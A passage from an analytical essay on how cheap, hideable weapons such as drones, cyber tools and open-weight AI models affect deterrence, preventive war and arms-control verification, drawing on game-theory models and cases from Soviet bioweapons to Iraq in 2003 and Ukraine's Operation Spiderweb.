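The top row matters most. A Shahed carries roughly 50 kilograms of explosive, so it would take about 300,000 of them to match the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, although many small explosions do more damage than one large one of the same total energy. Weapons that survive an attack deter an enemy only if they can do more damage than it could bear, so a state can hide a thousand drones and be sure of hitting back, yet still fail to deter.

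Waltz's optimism therefore does not extend to cheap weapons in general. He wrote that weapons that make attack or blackmail more effective raise the chance of war, and raise it further as they spread. By his reasoning, the spread of drones could be welcome if they make ground harder to take, but not if they mainly hit power stations. He also called the slow spread of nuclear weapons fortunate, because rapid change can be unsettling.

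Sagan's worries about organizations carry over better, though the stakes are lower. In December 2023 a Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the nuclear debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. A single failure with drones is a tragedy, but the world survives it, so the danger depends on how often deterrence fails and whether a failure draws in a nuclear power.

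### When the attacker may stay unidentified

A victim also has to know whom to retaliate against. Suppose a state would gain 10 units from an attack. If it would lose 1,000 units to retaliation, a 1 percent chance of being identified and punished cancels the gain. If it would lose only 20, the chance has to be 50 percent. Doubt about who attacked therefore weakens deterrence most when the punishment is mild, as it usually is with cheap weapons. Waltz could dismiss anonymous nuclear attacks on the grounds that no one would run even a small risk of being found out.

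Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, expects attribution to be fairly easy for missiles, because sensors will probably identify where they came from, but potentially very hard for cyberattacks and some biological attacks. A victim may still blame someone on other grounds and respond, possibly with nuclear weapons if the attack was severe enough. An attacker who hopes to stay anonymous can therefore start a war that neither side wanted. Waltz saw a related danger for weak states. He thought a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful even about what it said, because the victim of someone else's anonymous attack might claim that Libya was responsible.

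Drone attacks are harder to trace than missile attacks but easier to trace than cyberattacks. Wreckage can show who made a drone but not always who launched it, because one maker may supply many countries. Turkey has supplied armed drones to 32 countries since 2021. In October 2026 Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on Nigerien territory, which Chad denied. Satellite images from the same year show Turkish-made Akinci drones at a remote Egyptian air base, but the drones may belong to Sudan's armed forces.

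Armed groups without a state are even harder to deter. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), ACLED, which tracks political violence, counts 469 such groups that used drones in an attack at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. Bata and Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, networks for sharing it and improvised production. Identifying a group is not enough to deter it if it has no cities or industries to threaten. A movement that governs territory has something to lose, but a small cell may not, so the practical response is to make its attacks fail.

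Treder warned in 2005 that cheap weapons could bring repeated coups and civil wars and break countries into hostile tribes. Drones have since spread to hundreds of groups, which fits the warning, but other evidence fits it less well. Government forces took part in 74 percent of the violent events that ACLED recorded in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier. War on the Rocks reports that more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks occur in the Middle East and North Africa. Most of these groups are also not competing with states to build the larger arsenal, so their drones are stronger evidence that cheap weapons spread violence than that they destabilize arms races.

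### Models that anyone can download

A frontier AI model costs a fortune in chips and electricity to train but very little to copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (making it "open-weight"), anyone can download it and run it on private computers. The developer can't recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards.

Leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed models in simulated cyberattacks and narrower technical tests, and put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January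 and May. The gap may be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

A state that downloads such a model gets a powerful tool but does not become a rival in developing new models. It depends on a few developers to keep publishing, and its model falls behind as soon as they stop. The download can still affect an arms race if a six-month-old model is good enough to design better weapons, or if defenders have not used those six months to prepare.

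Many weapons also require skills that people cannot easily learn from an AI model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modeled the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

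The AI group got further at almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than written advice does.

The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants used models from the summer of 2025, and current models are far more capable. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a novice acting alone would have to obtain. The results suggest that in mid-2025 the need for practical skill was still a large part of the barrier to entry. They are weak evidence about states,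 which can hire trained biologists.

### Chips, trade and Taiwan

Treder feared that self-sufficiency would remove an economic reason for peace, and imagined people making powerful computers at home for about a dollar a pound. Frontier AI, by contrast, depends on a few specialized companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train leading models, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Almost no country can produce a frontier model without foreign suppliers.

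This dependence limits the number of competitors, at least among those who train models rather than copy them. It may also restrain those competitors, but that is less clear. A war over Taiwan would probably stop production there, so both the United States and China have a reason to avoid one. China would gain little by capturing the factories, because they could not run for long without imported parts, materials and technical support.

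American export controls weaken this restraint. Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, under rules it has revised several times. Suppose that, without controls, a war would cut off chips worth 100 units a year to each country. If controls already deny China 70 of its 100, China would lose only another 30 in a war, while the United States would still lose 100. China might then see the destruction of Taiwan's factories as a way to narrow the American lead.

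Dependence can lead to war when a state expects to lose its supplies, as Japan did in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off sales that summer. Japan attacked in December. Waltz describes a Japanese plan to seize enough resources to continue the conquest of China, then defend a limited perimeter until the Americans accepted a compromise. Chip production would be harder for a conqueror to take over than oil production, and China's leaders would also have to weigh the loss of other trade and the danger of nuclear war. But controls meant to preserve a lead can persuade the weaker side that its position will only get worse.

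Cheap drones need parts that are far less specialized, and trade in those parts has not prevented war either. Russia and Ukraine both build their drones with Chinese components. Treder's forecast of self-sufficiency is therefore wrong for today's AI and drones, and his assumption that dependence keeps the peace is weak. The United States and China are both spending heavily to make more advanced chips at home. If they succeed, either could still train new models after losing access to Taiwan's factories in a war.

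## What hidden weapons do to deterrence, preventive war and arms control

Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to grow weaker if they waited. Leaders can feel the same pressure when they suspect a rival of arming in secret. Whether an attack makes sense then depends on how strong the suspicion is and whether the attacker would know what to hit.

### When a coming shift in power leads to war

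War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on its likely outcome should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail: governments hide what they know about their own strength, and they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models two states, A and B, bargaining over a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a probability p of winning all of it, and the war destroys a fraction d of its value. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from a war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so peace would leave them an extra d to share.

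A coming shift in power can make this bargain impossible. Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning today and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. A can expect 0.56 of that value from fighting now. If B's new weapons will soon cut A's chance to 30 percent, B will then insist on at least 0.56 for itself, leaving A with at most 0.44, so A does better to attack at once. Ignoring anything B might concede in the meantime, A gains from preventive war when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of value that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. Here 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If A's chance would fall only to 50 percent, the product would be 0.16, and A should wait.

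Both states would still gain if B promised to accept A's present terms even after B became stronger. But nobody could enforce that promise, and B would have good reason to break it. Powell argues that this commitment problem, combined with a large and rapid shift in power, explains pre-emptive attacks as well as preventive war. A state that loses the chance to strike first also becomes weaker, but within hours rather than years. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can offset the shift with a series of concessions. Gubrud's overnight buildup would leave no time for that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to a state that is close to developing superintelligent AI, and considers the commitment problem the greater of Fearon's two dangers.

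Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require a shift in power. If deterring a rival costs 3 units a year and a government discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the total cost in today's terms is 60 units. A war that cost 40 units and removed the threat for good would look cheaper. Cheap weapons weaken this motive if defenses against them are also cheap, and strengthen it otherwise.

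Many shifts in power happen because a government decides to arm, and rivals can try to deter that decision. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that peace prevails if rivals can observe the decision perfectly, because a government that knows it would be attacked for starting a weapons program does not start one. If a government can hide its program, it may hope to finish its arsenal before its rivals find out. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a program.

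Governments could prevent some of these wars by showing each other how strong they are, but Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to explain why they often don't. Before the war, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians refused to make real concessions because they believed Japan would not dare to fight. Japan might have changed their minds by proving its strength, but a bare claim would have looked like a bluff, and explaining its plans in full would have helped Russia counter them.

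### Attacking on suspicion

An invented example shows how secrecy changes the preventive-war calculation. A state suspects that its rival has a secret weapons program. A strike would cause the state a loss of 0.15 and, if the program exists, would prevent a loss of 0.6. Striking is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the program exists is above 25 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.6). The state's initial estimate is 30 percent, so it would attack.

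Now suppose inspectors search first and find nothing. In 1,000 cases like this one, 300 rivals would have a program and 700 would not. Inspectors who catch 90 percent of programs would miss 30, so if they find nothing, the chance that the rival has a program is 30 in 730, or about 4 percent. Inspectors who catch only 20 percent would miss 240, and the chance would be 240 in 940, or about 26 percent.

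Concealment also makes a program harder to destroy. If the attacker doesn't know where everything is and a strike succeeds only 40 percent of the time, the strike averts an average loss of 0.24 instead of 0.6. The attacker would then have to be 62.5 percent sure before striking.

| Situation | Chance that a program exists | Chance needed to justify a strike | Does the strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
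| No inspection | 30% | 25% | Yes |
| Inspectors who catch 90% of programs find nothing | 4% | 25% | No |
| Inspectors who catch 20% of programs find nothing | 26% | 25% | Yes, barely |
| No inspection, and a strike succeeds 40% of the time | 30% | 62.5% | No |

Concealment thus keeps rivals suspicious but also denies them a target. The state in most danger is one whose rivals know where a weapons program would be but can't tell whether it exists, such as a state with a single large nuclear plant that might serve military purposes. A state with missile submarines is much safer, because its rivals know the submarines exist but can't find them.

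Repeating weak inspections can make them more useful than they appear in the table. If a second search with a 20 percent chance of success found nothing, it would lower the suspicion from 26 to about 22 percent, which is below the threshold. But this works only if the second team might notice something the first one missed, which it wouldn't if the same false wall hid the weapons from both.

The lack of a target doesn't always protect the suspected state either, because an invader can occupy the whole country and look for the weapons afterwards. Suppose the attacker loses 0.3 by invading, twice as much as by striking, but an invasion always ends the program. Invading is worthwhile when the chance that a program exists is above 50 percent. A government that was 55 percent sure would reject the unreliable strike and invade.

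### Why a secret weapon cannot deter

A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but it fails to prevent an attack because nobody outside the Soviet government has heard of it. The Soviet short-range nuclear weapons hidden in Cuba in 1962 could not deter an attack for the same reason.

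The Soviet government in the film could have announced its machine without making it less destructive, but some real weapons work only as long as the enemy doesn't understand them. The United States kept its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines secret during the 1960s because it feared the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring later gave the secret away, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost advantage. A government that announces it can find submarines or disable missiles may be suspected of bluffing, but proving the claim may show its rival how to respond.

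Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask whether they could replace it and how easily the enemy could counter it. East German intelligence sources described an American program of the early 1980s, Canopy Wing, meant to interfere with Soviet military command, including the control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so secrecy was the obvious choice. In 1983, by contrast, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were slow to change their procedures. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, likewise concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability they can duplicate when they doubt the adversary can counter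 it.

A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false technical details. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. A government may also want its rival to respond. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken suggests revealing some weapons to make competitors spend money on defenses against something they only partly understand.

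Some AI-enabled weapons lose their value once they are revealed, but others don't. A cyber tool that relies on an undiscovered flaw may become useless once its owner demonstrates it, because the target can repair the flaw. A stockpile of attack drones would still work after being shown in public, so its owner can hide it in peacetime and reveal it in a crisis, although the damage the drones could do may be too small to deter anyone. The need for secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle to deterrence with cyber weapons, but a much smaller one with drones.

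### When ambiguity restrains a rival

A state can also let its rivals suspect that it has a weapon without confirming it. Israel has long done this with nuclear weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study whether such ambiguity makes the world more dangerous. In their model, a strong state faces a weak one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The strong state's leader may be a dove who never wants to attack, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the weak state is probably unarmed.

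Suppose an opportunist would gain 0.3 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 0.5 by attacking an armed one. The opportunist will not attack a weak state if the chance that it is armed is above 37.5 percent. Inspections would remove this doubt, and the opportunist would then attack any state that turned out to be unarmed. Weak states would therefore have a strong reason to arm before the inspectors came. If the doubt remains, an unarmed state gets some of the protection of weapons without paying for them, so it has less reason to build any.

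Baliga and Sjöström find that hawks and doves both prefer ambiguity. They have already decided what to do, so they don't need to know whether the weak state is armed, and they want it to stay unarmed. Only opportunists want inspections. An armed weak state may also prefer to say nothing, because the strong state might take an announcement as a sign that the weak state's leader is reckless enough to share the weapons with terrorists. But under ambiguity, some opportunists will attack an armed state because they wrongly guess it is unarmed, and a weak state may suffer so much from these mistakes that it would rather disclose everything.

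The price of the weapon largely determines whether ambiguity helps. If arming is expensive enough, weak states won't arm even when inspections reveal their weakness, so inspections do no harm. If arming is so cheap that weak states would do it anyway, ambiguity restrains almost nobody and only deprives the opportunist of information. Ambiguity reduces arming when the price is between these extremes. The cheapest weapons probably fall outside that range, so the model is less reassuring about drones than about nuclear weapons.

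Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) are more pessimistic in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*. In their models, two states decide how heavily to arm and then bargain. Neither has any secrets at the start, but each has reason to arm unpredictably. If B were sure that A had bought 100 missiles, B would offer terms that suited a state with 100 missiles, and A could save money by secretly buying 50. If B expected only 50, A might gain by secretly buying more. Unpredictable arming protects each state from being exploited, but sometimes one state will demand too much or offer too little, and they will fight.

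The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both find that governments deliberately create uncertainty, which can lead to a war that full information would have prevented. Baliga and Sjöström add that full information may lead to more weapons. Making arms more expensive is not a reliable remedy either, since Meirowitz and Morelli find in related work that it can make destructive wars more likely.

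### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can detect secret arming, but states seldom agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn about permitted ones and about the bases they visit, including the guards and the condition of the equipment. That information could help the other side win an arms race or a war.

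In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A rewards it for complying. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, B will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value created by the deal, which B loses if A catches it, G is what B gains by becoming armed, and k is the cost of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 1, G is 10 and k is 0.05. If B has a 2 percent chance of success each month, A needs about a 13 percent chance of detecting cheating each month. If B works twice as fast and has a 4 percent chance of success, the required chance of detection rises to about 32 percent. A treaty on weapons that states can make quickly therefore needs much better monitoring.

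This required detection rate is a minimum, but the trade-off between transparency and security also sets a maximum, because at some point A learns so much that it would rather attack B or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If A needs a detection rate of 32 percent but B can't safely allow more than 25 percent, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however fast B could arm, because A would learn of any violation immediately and be no worse off than without a treaty. Speed alone therefore does not rule out arms control, although this result requires that inspectors can see everything. The model also assumes that everyone learns about a weapon as soon as it is finished, which is more realistic for a weapon meant to intimidate than for one meant to surprise.

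The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so limits would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would notice the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have weakened Britain's promise to defend France.

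American and Soviet negotiators later found a way around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realized it didn't want to give Soviet inspectors that much access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, the Americans could use a sensor to tell whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without learning the technical details of permitted missiles.

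Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is evidence that the trade-off is common, but not that it decided each negotiation. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block treaties mainly because states refuse the monitoring that would satisfy them. This is plausible, but hawks who oppose any agreement with the enemy can also use weak monitoring as an excuse.

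Technology with civilian uses makes the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which builds on Volpe's earlier work on nuclear technology, considers two characteristics. Distinguishability, in the paper's narrower sense, is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. If a weapon resembles a civilian product, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors also see many other secrets. The paper examines 24 technologies, which yield 29 cases because some changed category over time.

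| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a treaty. Two cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. | Inspectors may learn too much, but spies and satellites are often enough. Sixteen cases, including warships and aircraft. |
| **Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate close inspection. Six cases, including nuclear technology. | The "dead zone", where treaties fail. Five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. |

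Countries can sometimes agree to limit a technology even when its military and civilian versions are similar, as they did with nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspections. But inspecting such a plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

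Anti-satellite weapons fell into the dead zone. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a full ban, and that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

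The theory's explanation of why other treaties succeeded is less certain. The superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart, because missiles moved into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and still used open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, but we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The dead zone contains only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments probably had little interest in limiting.

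Drones and cyber weapons, which come closest to being "cheap and hidden", are both in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join them, though that depends on how much of an AI program outsiders can detect. They suggest limiting what states do with such technology instead of what they own. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Such a rule needs far less inspection, but other states learn of a violation only after someone has used the weapon.

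### The Soviet program that stayed hidden

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling. The treaty has no inspection system. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet government secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found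 the Soviet explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the program had continued in violation of the treaty.

Moscow hid an enormous weapons program for about 17 years from rivals that were looking for it, which supports the view that dual-use technology can defeat outside monitoring. The program could not deter anyone while it stayed secret, and Moscow never revealed it for that purpose.

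It did not cause a preventive war either, mainly because of nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, a strike is never worthwhile if it harms the attacker more than the loss it would avert, even if the attacker is certain that the program exists. An attack on Soviet laboratories could have started a nuclear war. The laboratories also didn't threaten America's ability to retaliate, so the coming shift in power was small by comparison. Two rivals with secure nuclear forces can apparently tolerate a great deal of hidden weapons work, but that is less reassuring for states without such forces.

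Hidden biological weapons damaged arms control. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. Outsiders could not prove that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and even a state that complied with the treaty could not prove it. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Russian teams toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the treaty, arguing that it would fail to catch cheaters and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

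### Iraq in 2003

Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition bombed the sites it knew about, but inspectors later discovered that it had missed a large part of the program. Iraq went on hiding most of its biological program until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its efforts to build weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Saddam continued to obstruct inspectors after that, even though there was little left for them to find.

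Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors to protect himself. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. Iraq obstructed them mostly at such sites. On recordings that American forces captured after the invasion, Iraqi leaders discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. In December 1998, after the inspectors had left, American and British aircraft bombed buildings of the security services that protected him, which must have confirmed his fears.

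Baliga and Sjöström describe a different motive. When an adviser suggested removing all doubt about Iraq's weapons, Saddam refused because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack, including Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, shows that ambiguity may be a state's best response when one adversary would attack if the state were weak and another would attack if it were becoming strong.

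Coe and Vaynman reject the idea that Saddam obstructed inspectors to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. The pattern of obstruction supports them, because a leader with only that aim could have blocked inspectors at any suspicious factory. But Saddam could have had both motives. Fear of assassination explains why he kept inspectors out of particular buildings, and fear of Iran helps explain why he did not do more to convince the world that he had disarmed.

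The last months before the war are harder to explain with Coe and Vaynman's theory. Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when American forces were already gathering nearby. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections, including visits to palaces, and found no active program, but the United States still invaded in March 2003.

This makes sense if American officials had strong suspicions and little faith in the search. Iraq had fooled intelligence analysts before, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. In terms of the earlier example, they assumed that inspectors would catch far fewer than 90 percent of programs. Even a search that catches 90 percent can fail to reassure a government that is nearly convinced. If the government starts out 80 percent sure that a program exists and the inspectors find nothing, it should still be about 29 percent sure, above the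 25 percent threshold.

Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons program. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that enough inspectors with permanent access to every possible site could have proved it. They may be right that this was technically possible, but the Bush administration might not have been willing to wait. Overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and historians still dispute how much the suspected weapons mattered to the decision to invade. Iraq is therefore good evidence that concealment can keep a false suspicion alive, but weaker evidence that better inspections would have prevented the war.

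The invasion also meant that American forces did not have to locate the weapons in advance. They occupied the country and then searched it without the limits that Saddam had tried to impose. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, reported in 2004 that there had been no stockpiles.

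## Fast production, surprise attack and the incentive to strike first

The United States took months to assemble its forces around Iraq, and everyone could watch. If a buildup took only a day, as in Gubrud's scenario, a rival that began a few hours late might lose before it was ready to fight.

### What a late start costs

If both sides start from the same size and grow at the same rate, the two-to-one disadvantage for each missed copying cycle in *Nanotechnology and International Security* gives a simple formula:

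lead ratio = 2^(response lag ÷ doubling time)

The response lag is the time between the start of one side's buildup and the start of the other's, including the time needed to notice the buildup and decide what to do. If forces double every 15 minutes, a one-hour lag lets the first side double four times and gain a 16:1 lead. If they double once a year, the lag must last a full year for the lead to reach 2:1.

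Drone production is growing far more slowly than the production Gubrud describes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. If it meets its 2026 target of 7 million, output will have doubled about once a year since 2023, though the doubling time will have lengthened from eight months to about fifteen. Production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, grew much faster. Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security, a doubling time of just under four months. Russian drone output rose by 68 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Ukrainian News, which implies a doubling time of 16 months.

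Robots matter more to Gubrud's argument than drones do, because a factory needs robots to build copies of itself. The world's stock of industrial robots has recently grown by about 10% a year, a rate that would double it in about seven years. Ukraine builds tens of thousands of military ground robots a year, according to a General Staff statement in RBC-Ukraine (2026), but these replace soldiers rather than factory workers.

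| What is growing | Doubling time | Lead after a one-month lag | Lead after a one-year lag | Lag that gives a 3:1 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's self-copying machines | 15 minutes | Resources run out first | Resources run out first | 24 minutes |
| Ukraine's first-person-view drones, 2022–2025 | 4 months | 1.19:1 | 8:1 | 6 months |
| Ukraine's drones of all kinds, 2023–2026 | 1 year | 1.06:1 | 2:1 | 19 months |
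| Industrial robots worldwide | 7 years | 1.01:1 | 1.10:1 | 11 years |

The four-month figure mostly reflects how few of these drones Ukraine made in 2022. Ukraine's expansion also depended on workers, Chinese parts and money, since drones do not build drone factories. The money included about $18.5 billion in the 2025 budget for domestically made drones, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. OSW also estimates that one brigade needs around 2,500 first-person-view drones a month. At that rate of use, a state at war can double its output without building up much of a stockpile.

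A lead in numbers may not give a military advantage either. Euromaidan Press cites a Bloomberg estimate that the United States makes 100,000 combat drones a year. By that count Ukraine makes about forty times as many, but most Ukrainian drones have a short range and would be no use in a war between the two. A difference in growth rates can also matter more than a head start. If one state doubles its output every 12 months and another every 18, the first will produce twice as much after three years, even if both start with the same output and neither hides it.

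For Gubrud's case to apply to ordinary factories, they would have to make most of their own machines with few workers and few imported parts. They would also have to double their capacity in much less time than rivals need to respond, and keep growing through several doublings before materials or electricity ran short. AI could help by taking over design and factory work, but the slow growth in industrial robots suggests that such factories are still a long way off. Secrecy can partly make up for slower growth. A state that doubled its forces once a year would gain a 3:1 lead if it could hide the buildup for 19 months.

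Converting civilian industry is a more realistic route to breakout. The Cipher Brief reports that China makes about 70 percent of the world's commercial drones, and quotes the defense analyst Samuel Bendett as saying the country could manufacture tens or perhaps hundreds of millions. Switching those factories to military work would cause a sudden jump in weapons output, which the formula does not describe. But rivals can already see most of the factories, so they can prepare before the conversion begins.

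### Whether obsolescence rewards early use

The pressure that Gubrud feared, to use an advantage before losing it, arises when one side is ahead and expects its rival to catch up. This is the usual motive for preventive war. Rapid obsolescence alone does not create that pressure, because if both sides' weapons age equally fast, their relative strength stays the same and neither loses by waiting.

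Under Powell's condition for preventive war, a state gains from attacking early only if it would lose a large lead by waiting. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are disputing, waiting would have to cut the attacker's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If a new drone raises a state's chance from 50 to 60 percent for six months, waiting until that advantage ends would cut it by only 10 points.

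Once a war has begun, both sides are already bearing its losses, so each has a strong reason to use a new weapon before the enemy can counter it. Russia did this with its jet-powered Shaheds in the summer of 2026. The rapid turnover of weapons in Ukraine therefore shows how armies behave during a war, but it is weak evidence that obsolescence causes wars.

Using a weapon can also make it obsolete, as with cyber tools that exploit a secret flaw. After a successful surprise attack, the victim looks for the same method everywhere, so a state may prefer to save the weapon until it would be most useful.

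Gubrud's own history of the Cold War suggests that the kind of innovation matters more than its pace. He considered the arrival of ballistic missiles the most destabilizing phase of the nuclear race because they could destroy bombers and other missiles within minutes, but mutual deterrence survived the three decades of improvements that followed.

Owners are probably most tempted to strike early when their weapons are already hidden near the targets. A drone hidden beside an enemy base could be found any day, while one in a warehouse at home may stay useful for months. If the risk of discovery is 5 percent a week, the chance that a weapon stays hidden for three months is only about half. Police search harder in a crisis, which gives the owner more reason to strike just when both sides are most afraid.

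### Hidden drones at Russia's bomber bases

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones in an operation it called Spiderweb. Ukraine smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from commercial trucks near the bases, according to *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The operation took 18 months to prepare. One target, the Belaya base in Siberia, is about 4,300 kilometers from Ukraine. A strike on another distant base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

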